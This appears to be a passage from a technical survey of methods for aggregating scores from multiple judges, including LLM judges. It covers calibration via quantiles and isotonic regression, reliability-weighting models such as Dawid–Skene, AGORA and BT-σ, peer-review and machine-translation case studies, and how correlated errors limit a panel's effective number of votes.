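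When all the judges score the same items, F_j depends only on rank, so quantile mapping is the same as rank normalisation. If G is uniform, averaging the results gives the Borda order, and Q wins again. Other choices of G change the spacing between places but not the information used. P, with two first places and a last, beats Q, with a first and two seconds, only if G puts first place further above second than second is above fourth. A normal distribution does not do this for four items. A distribution in which excellence is rare might, but the choice of G would not depend on the judges' scores.

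Quantiles are still useful for checking whether judges disagree about more than scale. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) did this for five automatic metrics, two of them LLM judges. They ranked the systems' translations of each paragraph under each metric and divided each ranking into ten bands. For 24 percent of about 370,000 translated paragraphs, the highest and lowest bands assigned by the metrics were at least six apart. No increasing transformation of any metric's scores could remove these disagreements.

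### Isotonic regression on items of known quality

The methods so far use only the panel's own scores. If some items have a known quality q_i, perhaps from careful expert ratings, one can instead learn what each judge's scores mean. Isotonic regression finds the function g_j that minimises

Σ_i (q_i − g_j(s_ij))²,

subject only to the condition that g_j never decreases. The analyst then replaces each new score s with g_j(s).

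Suppose judge C has scored five reference responses 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and their known qualities are 2, 4, 3, 6 and 8. The second and third qualities are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, 3.5. The fitted values are 2, 3.5, 3.5, 6 and 8. C's scores for P, S and R (50, 65 and 80) then become 2, 3.5 and 6. Q's score of 95 is above every reference score, so without further assumptions the method can only give it 8.

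This approach has two advantages over z-scores. Its output is on the scale of the reference qualities, so it can show that all four responses are bad, whereas mean z-scores always average zero. It also gives little influence to a judge whose scores are unrelated to quality, because repeated averaging flattens that judge's function.

The drawback of calibration is that it requires labeled reference items. With few of them, the calibration function has only a few steps, and distinct scores become ties. The relationship between scores and reference ratings must also hold for new items, so a change to an LLM judge's prompt or scale may require new labels. If a judge overrates long answers, a single function for all its scores will correct only its average error, and long answers will keep their advantage. Errors in the reference ratings will also carry over into the calibrated scores.

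Isotonic regression and the other methods never reverse a judge's order, so they cannot make A, B and C agree. Calibration only changes how much C's objection counts.

### Wang and Shah's theorem

All these methods need an assumption about the judges or some items of known quality. Wang and Shah asked whether scores are useful without either, when each f_j could be any increasing function, even one chosen by an adversary. They began with two items and two reviewers, each scoring one item assigned at random. This produces no rankings, so a rank-based rule can only guess.

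Suppose two reviewers are each randomly assigned one of two items. Reviewer 1 would give the better item 0.9 and the worse one 0.6, while reviewer 2 would give them 0.3 and 0.1. Choosing the item with the higher score always selects reviewer 1's item, which is the better one only half the time. Wang and Shah prove that no deterministic rule is guaranteed to beat a random guess. A rule that always picks the higher score fails when one reviewer's scores all exceed the other's, as here. A rule that picks the lower score for some pair of scores fails when both reviewers use the same scale and give that pair.

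Their solution is to pick the item with the higher score with probability

(1 + w(|y₁ − y₂|)) / 2,

where y₁ and y₂ are the scores and w is any strictly increasing function with values from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The larger the gap, the more likely the rule is to follow it. With w(x) = x/(1 + x), the two possible assignments work out as follows:

- If reviewer 1 gets the better item, the scores are 0.9 and 0.1. The gap is 0.8 and w is 0.444, so the rule correctly picks the higher score with probability 72.2 percent.
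- If reviewer 2 gets the better item, the scores are 0.3 and 0.6. The gap is 0.3 and w is 0.231, so the rule correctly picks the lower score with probability 38.5 percent.

Each assignment is equally likely, so the rule is right 55.3 percent of the time. It works because the gap tends to be larger when the better item has the higher score. Here the two gaps differ by 0.5, which is the sum of how much higher each reviewer would score the better item (0.3 and 0.2). Since both functions are increasing, that sum is always positive. The same argument holds when the reviewers' scales overlap, so the rule beats guessing for every pair of increasing functions.

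Wang and Shah extend the result to rankings of more than two items, where each reviewer compares one pair and some pairs go uncompared. Their method starts with an order that fits all the comparisons, then applies the randomised rule to neighbouring items whose order the comparisons leave open. If every true ranking is equally likely beforehand, this method is strictly more likely to recover the whole ranking than any rule that uses only the reviewers' orders.

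The theorem refutes the claim that only the order is usable when nothing is known about the judges' scales. But the gain it guarantees may be tiny. If the reviewers in the example used a 0–100 scale, with the same w, the rule would be right only 50.5 percent of the time, because w is close to 1 for both gaps. No choice of w could reach 75 percent in this case, and getting close would require knowing the likely gaps in advance.

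The protection also reduces accuracy when the reviewers are well calibrated. In one of Wang and Shah's simulations, the rule made about 9 percent fewer errors than guessing when one reviewer added a full point to every score. When both reviewers reported the true values, it made about 25 percent fewer errors than guessing and so was right roughly 62 percent of the time, while choosing the higher score would have been right every time. A randomised rule can also give different results on the same scores, which would be hard to defend to an author whose paper it rejected.

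The more serious limitation for a panel is that the main theorems assume noiseless scores. Under this assumption, reviewers differ only in their miscalibration, so the disagreement between A, B and C could not arise. If even one reviewer scored all the items, that reviewer's order would be correct, and the gaps between scores would add nothing.

Wang and Shah show that the two-item rule still beats guessing when every score contains independent noise from the same distribution. This assumption excludes judges who make more errors than others and judges with different opinions. The theorem is therefore of little use in choosing between P and Q, because that choice depends on how much weight to give C.

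### Calibration in peer review

Calibrating scores is hard at conferences because each reviewer sees only a few papers. John Langford saw normalising scores do harm at ICML 2012, and his explanation was that the papers assigned to a reviewer varied in quality much more than reviewers varied in severity. A reviewer with a low average had probably received weak papers, and normalisation raised those papers' scores.

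Figures from another machine-learning conference, NeurIPS 2014, make this explanation plausible. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (2023) quotes an earlier analysis in which each score is the sum of the paper's quality, the reviewer's general leniency and random error. With the variance of quality set to 1, the variance was 0.19 for leniency and 1.01 for error.

These numbers give a rough estimate of when normalising helps. Subtracting a reviewer's mean removes the 0.19, but the mean also includes the quality of the other papers and the errors in their scores. If the reviewer has k randomly assigned papers, this adds a variance of 2.01/(k − 1) relative to the paper's own quality. With four papers, the subtraction removes 0.19 and adds 0.67. It helps only with about twelve or more papers. Z-scores also require estimating a standard deviation from the same few scores. With only two papers, they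 are always 1 and −1, so they show only the order.

A smaller correction can avoid the harm. On the same figures, if a reviewer with four papers averages one point below everyone else, the best estimate of that reviewer's severity is only about 0.27 points. Subtracting this much makes sense, but it will change few decisions. Whether correction helps also depends on what people are judging. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* found that when participants rated the quality of reviews, the variance of leniency was about 0.45 times the variance of quality for most groups of raters and 0.78 times for the papers' authors.

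Information from outside the conference could also help. *Calibration with Privacy in Peer Review* (2022) simulates 100 reviewers with three papers each and includes a case where the organisers already know every reviewer's unit and shift. Organisers might be able to estimate these from a reviewer's past scores if the reviewer's habits are stable.

*Least Square Calibration for Peer Reviews* (Tan, Bei and colleagues, 2021) does not assume that every reviewer receives equally good papers. Its method estimates the papers' qualities and the reviewers' scoring functions together, choosing those that explain the scores with the smallest total squared error in the reviewers' perception of quality. The analyst decides in advance what kinds of function to allow, from straight lines to any increasing curve.

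The method relies on papers that reviewers share. Suppose reviewer 1 gives two shared papers 4 and 6, and reviewer 2 gives the same papers 50 and 70. If both scales are linear and there is no noise, one point from reviewer 1 is worth ten from reviewer 2, and reviewer 2's 90 for a third paper corresponds to an 8. One shared paper would not determine both the unit and the shift. The analyst can then treat these two reviewers as one and add any other reviewer, or merged group, that shares at least two papers with them. Tan and colleagues prove that the papers' qualities, including the relative sizes of the gaps between them, can be recovered with certainty if and only if such merging eventually covers every paper.

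Noise makes calibration much harder. If reviewer 1 had given the second shared paper 5 instead of 6, reviewer 2's 90 would convert to 6 instead of 8. The method consistently beat averaging in Tan and colleagues' experiments, and it did better the more the analyst knew about the form of the functions, but the data were synthetic. With random error as large as at NeurIPS 2014, an analyst could learn little about a reviewer's unit from two shared papers.

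Miscalibration can also affect whole fields. *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) analysed 50,289 papers submitted to the ICLR conference from 2021 to 2026. Among 2026 papers with an average score of about 5, acceptance rates typically differed by 6 percentage points between two topics, and by 15 points between the topics at the 90th and 10th percentiles.

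Subtracting each topic's mean score would correct for differences in reviewer strictness, but it would also erase any real differences in average paper quality between topics. The 20 topics with the lowest acceptance rates averaged 4.49, and the 20 with the highest averaged 5.11. Xu and colleagues stress that they cannot tell from their data whether reviewers in the first group were stricter or the papers were weaker. The final decisions did not compensate for low scores, since papers in the first group were also accepted less often at the same score. That is only weak evidence about quality, because the groups were defined by acceptance rates.

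Some reviewers rank papers as well as scoring them, and area chairs, who oversee the decisions, may use or ignore the rankings. *Integrating Rankings into Quantized Scores* combines the two into a single real-valued score for each review. If a reviewer gives two papers a 6 but ranks one higher, the new scores can reflect that preference, which the original scale was too coarse to record.

### Calibration in translation campaigns

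Organisers of translation evaluations have more control over who scores what. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues tested normalisation on nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators. The translators marked errors, which a formula turned into scores. Besides raw scores and z-scores, Riley and colleagues tried multiplying each rater's scores so that all raters had the same mean, which suits a scale where zero means "no errors". In a fourth version, they also gave more weight to raters who found more errors, reasoning that experts rarely mark false errors but often miss real ones.

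They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings and measured how often all the statistically significant differences between systems in one study went in the same direction in another. They recommended z-scores for each rater, but only weakly, because the largest gains came in studies that ignored their advice to give each rater an equal share of the work and to have the same rater score every system's translation of a given text. When a study follows that advice, a strict rater lowers every system's score, so there is less for z-scores to correct. Their test also measures whether results repeat, so it can't reveal a bias that all the raters share.

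*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) follows Riley and colleagues in using z-scores. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) also standardises each worker's ratings, which changes the rankings of the systems. But a human reference translation, ranked alongside the systems, should have come near the top and still came last after standardising, both when workers judged text alone and when they judged with audio.

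The WMT25 campaign, run by the 2025 Conference on Machine Translation, had to combine automatic metrics with very different scales. For each metric, Kocmi and colleagues calculated

z = (x − median) / max(ε, Q₁₀₀ − Q₂₅),

where x is a system's average score, Q₁₀₀ and Q₂₅ are the highest score and the 25th percentile among the systems, and ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero. They then averaged the results with equal weights. They chose this formula because one terrible system can stretch a scale that runs from the worst score to the best, squeezing the good systems together.

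The formula solves the problem that response T caused for z-scores. With T included, the distance from the 25th percentile to the top is 7 for A, 4 for B and 45 for C. P still leads, with an average of 0.47 to Q's 0.31. The formula still depends on the candidate set, since adding enough mediocre systems would move the percentile, but adding a single bad one has limited effect.

Scaling did not prevent some very poor results. For English to Egyptian Arabic, the combined metrics put Shy-hunyuan-MT first and GPT-4.1 well below it, but human raters gave Shy-hunyuan-MT 3.2 out of 100 and GPT-4.1 77.0. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) lists the individual scores. Both LLM judges, one of which was GPT-4.1 itself, scored GPT-4.1 higher, while all three metrics trained to imitate human ratings gave the higher score to Shy-hunyuan-MT.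 A majority vote using the five sets of ranks would therefore also have placed Shy-hunyuan-MT above GPT-4.1.

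## The case for estimating how reliable each judge is

Calibration puts judges' scores on a common scale but leaves open which judges to believe, as the Egyptian Arabic translations showed.

A third school treats both ranks and scores as noisy measurements of latent quality and focuses on how much weight to give each judge. Its methods estimate these weights from the panel's own evaluations, without human labels.

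### Inferring reliability from agreement

The simplest version is the one-factor model of classical test theory, which Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, uses to analyse panels of LLM judges. Judge j's standardised score for item i is

z_ij = r_j·q_i + e_ij,

where the latent quality q_i has a variance of 1 and e_ij is independent noise with a variance of 1 − r_j². The judge's reliability, r_j, is the correlation between its scores and quality. Nobody can observe q_i, but under this model the correlation between two judges is the product of their reliabilities, and anyone can calculate that from the scores. With three judges there are three correlations and three unknowns, so for judge A

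r_A² = ρ_AB · ρ_AC / ρ_BC.

Four responses are far too few for this calculation. Suppose A, B and C have also scored several hundred other responses, and that the correlations are 0.72 between A and B, 0.18 between A and C, and 0.16 between B and C. Their reliabilities are then 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2. The best estimate of quality weights each judge's standardised scores in proportion to r_j/(1 − r_j²). C gets only 3 percent of the weight, and P wins easily. If the correlations were instead 0.12, 0.36 and 0.27, the reliabilities would be 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9, C would get 85 percent of the weight, and Q would win.

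The scores for P, Q, R and S are the same in both cases. The winner depends on how the judges behaved on other items, so the method cannot detect when a usually careless judge is right about P.

A judge that rates at random has zero reliability and gets no weight, whereas a plain mean of three judges would give it a third of the weight. Ahn proves that adding random judges to a panel always makes the mean less accurate but does not lower the accuracy that ideal weights could achieve.

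### Dawid–Skene

The best-known model of this kind dates from 1979, when the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene proposed estimating a full table of error rates for each judge. Every item has one true level c, and E_j(c, k) is the probability that judge j gives the score k to an item whose true level is c. If p_c is the share of items at level c, the probability that item i belongs there, given all its scores, is proportional to

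p_c · Π_j E_j(c, s_ij).

Anyone who knew the true levels could fill in the tables by counting, and anyone who knew the tables could work out the levels from the formula. Since both are unknown, the usual fitting procedure (expectation–maximisation) alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess at each item's level, such as the share of judges who chose each score.
2. For each judge, count how often it gave each score to items at each level, and use the counts as its table.
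3. Use the formula to recalculate the probability of each level for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

Judges that often contradict the current estimates get less informative tables, so they have less influence in the next round. With two equally common levels, a judge that is right 90 percent of the time multiplies the odds of the level it reports by 9, and one that is right 60 percent of the time multiplies them by 1.5. The first judge outweighs two of the second kind who disagree with it. A judge that is right half the time leaves the odds unchanged. A judge that scores at random also has no effect when there are more levels, because its chance of giving any particular score doesn't depend on the true level.

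The tables can describe almost any habit, including a judge that regularly confuses 3 with 4. But a scale with K levels requires K(K − 1) probabilities per judge, which is 90 for judge A's ten-point scale and 10,100 for judge C's scale from 0 to 100. Judge B's unbounded rewards would first have to be grouped into bins. A few hundred items are too few to estimate this many probabilities.

### The graded-response model

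AGORA reduces the number of parameters by using the fact that the levels are in order. It adopts the graded-response model, which psychologists developed for test questions with ordered answers. The probability that judge j gives item i a score of at least k is

Pr(s_ij ≥ k) = L(α_j·q_i − t_jk), with L(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The thresholds t_jk capture leniency and other habits in using the scale. A lenient judge has low thresholds, so even a mediocre item is likely to get a high score. The discrimination α_j is the judge's reliability. If the threshold is zero and two items have qualities of −1 and 1, a judge with a discrimination of 3 has a 5 percent chance of putting the first item above the threshold and a 95 percent chance of putting the second above it. With a discrimination of 0.1, the chances are 48 and 52 percent.

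This requires K parameters per judge, which is 10 for A and 101 for C. The model also has the main advantage of ranks. Because the thresholds can lie anywhere, relabelling a judge's levels with any increasing function does not change the estimated order of the items.

The fitting loop resembles the one for Dawid–Skene. AGORA starts with equal discriminations for all judges and calculates a probability distribution for each item's quality. Given those distributions, it finds the thresholds and discrimination that best explain each judge's scores, then recalculates the distributions. This continues for twelve rounds. When judges rate several dimensions, such as coherence and relevance, AGORA also estimates how strongly the dimensions correlate, so it can use scores on one to help estimate quality on another.

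The estimated quality is approximately a weighted average of what each judge's score implies, with weight

w_ij = α_j² · v_ij.

The factor v_ij is large when the item is near the judge's thresholds and small where the judge gives nearly everything the same score. A strict judge may therefore get more weight among excellent items than among poor ones. Because the discrimination is squared, a judge with a discrimination of 0.1 gets about a thousandth of the weight of a judge with a discrimination of 3, if v is the same for both.

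In Ahn's analysis, Dawid–Skene and a version of AGORA adapted to discrete quality levels are equally efficient when there are two levels. With one set of simulated judges, Dawid–Skene eventually needs about 3.6 times as many items to reach the same accuracy with three levels and 12 times as many with five. This comparison assumes that both models are correct.

### How much AGORA gains

Ahn tested the method on three benchmarks with human ratings: 1,600 news summaries (SummEval), 360 dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and 19,725 English–German translations (WMT22). Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and several open-weight models. Ahn then applied each method either to all the items or to 15 random samples of 50 items, and used the human ratings only to test the results. The table gives the average Spearman correlations with the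 human ratings.

| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Median | 0.524 | 0.548 | 0.683 | 0.669 | 0.430 | 0.427 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.536 | 0.558 | 0.718 | 0.705 | 0.439 | 0.438 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
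| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

AGORA beat the mean in at least 95 percent of the panels on every benchmark, but the gains were small. On all of SummEval, the correlation rose from 0.543 to 0.568, and on all of WMT22 from 0.434 to 0.439. The consistency is also weaker evidence than it seems, because ten models can form only 252 different panels of five, and two random panels share half their members on average.

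Much simpler methods achieve a large part of the gain. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest score for each item. Another method removes the judge that agrees least with the rest and averages the other four. This second method came within 0.007 of AGORA on SummEval and did slightly better on 50 translations. The larger difference on Topical-Chat comes partly from AGORA's use of several dimensions at once. Without that feature, its correlation on all the dialogue responses was 0.718, practically the same as Dawid–Skene's 0.717. With 50 items, however, AGORA was clearly ahead of Dawid–Skene even without using several dimensions, as the difference in their number of parameters would suggest.

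Better estimates of reliability would probably not raise these figures much. In Ahn's example of five judges with reliabilities from 0.4 to 0.8, perfectly chosen weights would produce a correlation of 0.89 with latent quality, compared with 0.86 for the plain mean, because averaging already cancels much of the noise. If all the judges are equally reliable, the mean is the best method, and estimating weights only adds error.

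For the same panel, Ahn's large-sample formula predicts that estimated weights have a 50 percent chance of beating the mean with 23 items and a 90 percent chance with 53. In simulations, they beat the mean 47 percent of the time with 25 items and 96 percent with 100. A panel that judges four responses to one prompt would therefore need to take its weights from earlier work.

The choice of judges may matter more than the weights. On SummEval, the ten models' individual correlations with the human ratings ranged from 0.402 to 0.566. The best model, Gemma 4 31B, did almost as well alone as the average panel under AGORA, but nobody would have known to choose it without human labels. Picking the single judge that agreed most with the others worked better than the mean on all of SummEval (0.560) but worse on all of Topical-Chat (0.672).

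### BT-σ

Reliability can also be estimated from pairwise comparisons. BT-σ, the method that *Who can we trust?* introduces, extends the Bradley–Terry model with a spread σ_j for each judge. The probability that judge j prefers item i to item h is

L((q_i − q_h)/σ_j).

If two items differ in quality by 1, a judge with a spread of 0.5 prefers the better one 88 percent of the time, and a judge with a spread of 5 prefers it 55 percent of the time. If a judge's preferences are random, no set of qualities predicts them, so the best fit gives each item in a pair close to a 50 percent chance of being preferred. That requires a very large spread, which leaves the judge with almost no influence on the ranking.

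BT-σ takes the probabilities that LLM judges assign to each preference and uses a standard optimiser to find the item qualities and each judge's spread that best fit them all. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model fitted to several judges' probabilities gives the same result as averaging the probabilities first, so it cannot distinguish a noisy judge from a precise one. With only one judge, the spread has no separate meaning, because doubling it and all the qualities leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged.

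*Who can we trust?* tested the method with eight open-weight models of up to 9 billion parameters. Plain averaging, which ranks items by their average probability of winning, had a Spearman correlation with human scores of 0.452 on SummEval and 0.546 on Topical-Chat. BT-σ reached 0.505 on SummEval and about 0.60 on Topical-Chat.

The ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which counts every judge equally, achieved most of this improvement, reaching 0.494 and 0.585. Estimating the judges' reliability added only about 0.01 on each benchmark. The reported significance tests compare the new methods with plain averaging, so they do not assess this smaller gain. The ordinary model's gain is puzzling, because every pair was compared equally often, and the model should then rank items exactly as their average probabilities do. The gain probably came from a correction for position bias. Before fitting the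 Bradley–Terry models, the researchers averaged each judge's probabilities over the two orders in which it could see a pair, and they do not describe doing so for plain averaging.

The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which uses human labels to calibrate the judges. It divides the log-odds of each judge's probabilities by a constant, chosen so that the probabilities match how often humans agree. This gave 0.502 on SummEval and 0.584 on Topical-Chat, slightly below BT-σ, even though the researchers had fitted the constants on the test data. Human labels could still be useful for weighting judges, because temperature scaling uses them to make the probabilities accurate rather than to choose the weights that give the best ranking.

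Ahn and *Who can we trust?* differ on whether a judge needs a separate reliability estimate for each dimension. Ahn holds that reliability varies sharply between dimensions and estimates it separately for each. In the BT-σ experiments, using a separate spread for each dimension raised the average correlation by less than 0.003 on both benchmarks. That may reflect the particular models, but it suggests one number per judge is often enough.

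Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, fit nearly the same model to plain verdicts, using a discrimination parameter γ_j in place of 1/σ_j. In one panel of eight LLM judges, the estimates of γ_j ranged from 3.5 for a Kimi model to 0.046 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, whose verdicts were close to random. Since the information in a verdict grows with the square of γ_j, one verdict from the Kimi model on two closely matched items is as informative as nearly 6,000 from the distilled model.

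They also used ten LLM judges to rank 20 older chatbots from Chatbot Arena. Estimating γ raised the Spearman correlation with the human-based ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, as in the human ranking, but GPT-4 led Claude-v1 by only 0.003, and each score had a confidence interval of about ±0.2.

The stronger argument for their model is that it estimates uncertainty more accurately. In simulations with judges of unequal reliability, 95 percent confidence intervals from the ordinary Bradley–Terry model contained the true qualities less often as the number of comparisons grew. Giving every judge the same weight biased the estimates, and more data only narrowed the intervals around the wrong values. The weighted model's intervals still contained the true qualities close to 95 percent of the time.

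Xu and colleagues prove that enough comparisons determine the qualities and discriminations, apart from an arbitrary zero point and unit. The direction of the ranking is also ambiguous, because reversing it and making every γ negative predicts exactly the same verdicts. They resolve this by requiring every γ to be positive, which assumes that judges tend to prefer better items. As a similar safeguard, AGORA reverses its estimates if they correlate negatively with the plain mean.

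### When judges' errors are related

Dawid–Skene, AGORA and BT-σ all assume that judges are independent given quality, meaning that once an item's quality is known, one judge's error does not help predict another's. Judges trained on similar data are unlikely to meet this condition.

Suppose that judges A and B always give the same verdict and are right 75 percent of the time, while judge C is right 85 percent of the time. A and B call a response good and C calls it bad. Treating the three as independent gives a 61 percent chance that the response is good. But B's verdict adds nothing to A's, so the correct figure is 35 percent.

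Estimating the reliabilities from agreement makes this worse. If A and B give identical scores, ρ_AB is 1 and their correlations with C are equal, so the formula for r_A² gives exactly 1. The method would treat A and B as perfectly reliable, however inaccurate they are. Xu and colleagues therefore warn that γ measures how well a judge follows the ranking the model has learned, not how correct the judge is.

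Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, relax the assumption for yes-or-no verdicts. In their model, the probability of a set of votes v (1 for yes, 0 for no), given the true answer, is proportional to

exp(Σ_j h_j·v_j + Σ_{j<k} W_jk·v_j·v_k).

The term h_j describes judge j's tendency to vote yes, which may depend on the true answer. The coupling W_jk is positive if judges j and k tend to vote yes together. If the couplings don't depend on the true answer, the best rule is still a weighted vote, but its weights account for the dependence between judges. If the couplings do depend on the true answer, agreement between two judges is itself evidence, and the best rule has to use pairs of votes.

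Balasubramanian and colleagues prove that assuming independence can cause errors that no number of extra judges will remove. In their example, every judge is better than chance. When the true answer is yes, the judges' votes are correlated, so a large majority usually votes yes but occasionally a large majority votes no. When the true answer is no, the vote is closer. A large majority for no is therefore a sign that the answer is yes, but a rule that assumes independence treats it as evidence for no. Real panels may never behave like this, but the proof shows that adding judges does not always make up for a wrong model.

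Their experiments used six LLM judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. On relevance, toxicity and summary correctness, a majority vote was right 80, 69 and 60 percent of the time. Weighting the judges while assuming independence raised this to 82, 72 and 61 percent, and the model with couplings that depend on the answer reached 90, 79 and 68 percent. Allowing for dependence helped more than estimating reliability alone, but it also needs more data, because six judges have 15 couplings for each possible answer. These results used between 1,000 and 3,000 unlabelled items.

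In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) look for the causes of related errors. They assume that scores reflect both quality and hidden confounders, such as length or style, that influence several judges. CARE starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix of the judges' scores, which shows how two judges are related after allowing for all the others. It splits this matrix into S − L, where S contains a few direct links between particular judges and L the effects of a few hidden factors. It then treats one factor as quality and weights the judges by how strongly they reflect it.

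Choosing the right factor is difficult. CARE normally uses the one behind the strongest shared variation, on the assumption that this is quality. If a shared preference for long answers had a stronger effect, CARE would measure length instead. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a few human ratings, or preferring a factor that influences all the judges about equally. The second check would not help if every judge favoured long answers.

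They tested panels of 11 to 20 small LLM judges on 12 datasets. The main version of CARE had the lowest average error on all six datasets with numerical scores. The largest improvement they report is 26.8 percent, over majority voting on the UltraFeedback dataset; the improvement over the plain mean there was 9 percent. On the other six datasets, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate five times, but the choice of version mattered a great deal. On SHP, a set of human preferences, the version built for discrete verdicts was right 70 percent of the time, the plain mean 63 percent, and the main version 54 percent.

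Two of the datasets also show that reliability weighting can do much worse than a majority vote. In both, the task is to choose the better or safer of two responses. A majority vote was right 70 percent of the time on each, but Dawid–Skene was right only 55 percent of the time, little better than tossing a coin. Shared errors are a plausible cause, although Zhao and colleagues did not isolate their effect.

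In Ahn's tests on all of SummEval, CARE's correlation was 0.559, higher than the mean's but lower than AGORA's. With 50 items, it did no better than the mean. Those panels had only five judges, which leaves little data for separating several hidden factors.

### Two score levels and three

The proof by Vossler and colleagues that two score levels can determine the true ranking of systems, while three or more may not, explains why such assumptions are hard to avoid. With two levels, let x be the share of a system's answers that are truly good. If a judge passes good answers with probability g and bad ones with probability b, it passes a share

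b + x(g − b)

of the system's answers. As long as g is greater than b and both are the same for every system, a better system gets more passes. The ranking is therefore correct even if nobody knows g or b. An LLM judge may favour its own answers, and Vossler and colleagues show that the ranking can still be recovered if those scores are left out, provided there are at least two judges and four systems.

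This argument fails when the scale has a third level. Suppose a judge gives system X 25 percent ones, 60 percent twos and 15 percent threes, and gives system Y 40, 25 and 35 percent. If the judge makes no mistakes, Y is better, with an average of 1.95 against 1.90. But suppose the judge wrongly gives a 1 to a quarter of the answers that deserve a 2. Then the true averages are 2.10 for X and 2.03 for Y, so X is better. Scoring more answers would not show which explanation is right.

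The theorem covers methods that use only how often each judge gives each score. Dawid–Skene and AGORA also use which judges agreed on which items. With at least three judges, this can supply the missing information, but only if the judges' errors are independent or the analyst has modelled their dependence correctly.

Vossler and colleagues prefer to show the uncertainty by placing a probability distribution over each judge's possible error rates and calculating how the ranking changes under different assumptions. They tested two weaker LLM judges on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems scored on three levels. When they assumed that a judge makes the same pattern of errors with every system, their 95 percent intervals contained a system's true rank only 56 percent of the time. This figure rose to 72 percent when they relaxed the assumption somewhat, and to 90 percent when they relaxed it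 much further.

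## The view that shared errors matter more than the rule

Methods that estimate judges' reliability work well when the judges' errors are unrelated, but need stronger assumptions when the errors are correlated. A fourth, more pessimistic school holds that a panel of judges who make the same mistakes provides little more information than one judge would, and that no rank-based or score-based rule can recover the missing information.

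In the example, the rules disagree about P and Q only because judge C ranks P last. Suppose instead that P contains a mistake and that C, like the other judges, missed it and ranked P first. Borda, Kemeny's rule, the mean z-score and any positively weighted mean of the z-scores would then all elect P, and nobody could detect the mistake from the scores.

### The effective number of votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the errors of real judges overlap. Nine language models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, labelled 1,000 items from each of three language-inference datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the judge decides whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses the more plausible of two hypotheses. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli counted a judge as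 wrong when it disagreed with the most common human answer.

For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated φ, the correlation between their errors. It is 1 if the two judges are wrong on exactly the same items and 0 if one judge's errors do not help predict the other's. If k judges each have an error variance of σ² and every pair has the same correlation, the variance of their mean error is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)φ) / k.

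For n independent judges it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

On MNLI, φ averaged 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Five judges with the same correlation would be worth 1.95, and no number of judges could exceed 1/0.391, or 2.56.

Choosing models from different companies helped very little. Pairs from the same family had an average φ of about 0.44, against 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most similar pair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), came from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step before answering made their errors more alike and lowered the effective number of votes to 1.94.

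Kohli also simulated what a majority vote would achieve if the judges erred independently. The simulation kept each judge's pattern of mistakes at each of three difficulty levels, defined by how much the human labels varied.

| Dataset | Effective votes | Majority vote (%) | Best single judge (%) | Simulated independent vote (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0 | 71.8 | 94.0 |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7 | 84.2 | 91.7 |
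| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7 | 91.2 | 96.3 |

The real panel fell short of the simulated one by 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were right only 90.9 percent of the time. Nine independent judges of this quality would almost never agree on a wrong answer.

Better aggregation closed little of the gap. Weighting judges by their accuracy, which requires human labels, raised the MNLI result from 72.0 to 72.2 percent. Dawid–Skene lowered it to 70.7 percent but closed 11 percent of the gap on AlphaNLI, the most either method achieved on any dataset. Weights that also used the correlations between judges closed 21 percent of the gap on RewardBench but did worse than a majority vote on AlphaNLI.

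The correct answer was usually among the votes. All nine judges were wrong on only 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, so at least one had the right label on 94.9 percent of them. The panel lacked a way to tell which judge to believe. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same pattern when 15 models answered legal questions: at least one was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on 84.3 percent and the best model on 90.5 percent.

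### Whether a different kind of judge makes different errors

If similar training causes the shared errors, a judge built differently might help. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with Jev, a model that gives a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared its 84 most confident errors on criteria with graded levels with the verdicts of three LLM judges. The LLM judges gave the same wrong answer as Jev 96 percent of the time. Based on their verdicts on other items with the same criterion and correct level, they would have been expected to match about 50 percent of the time.

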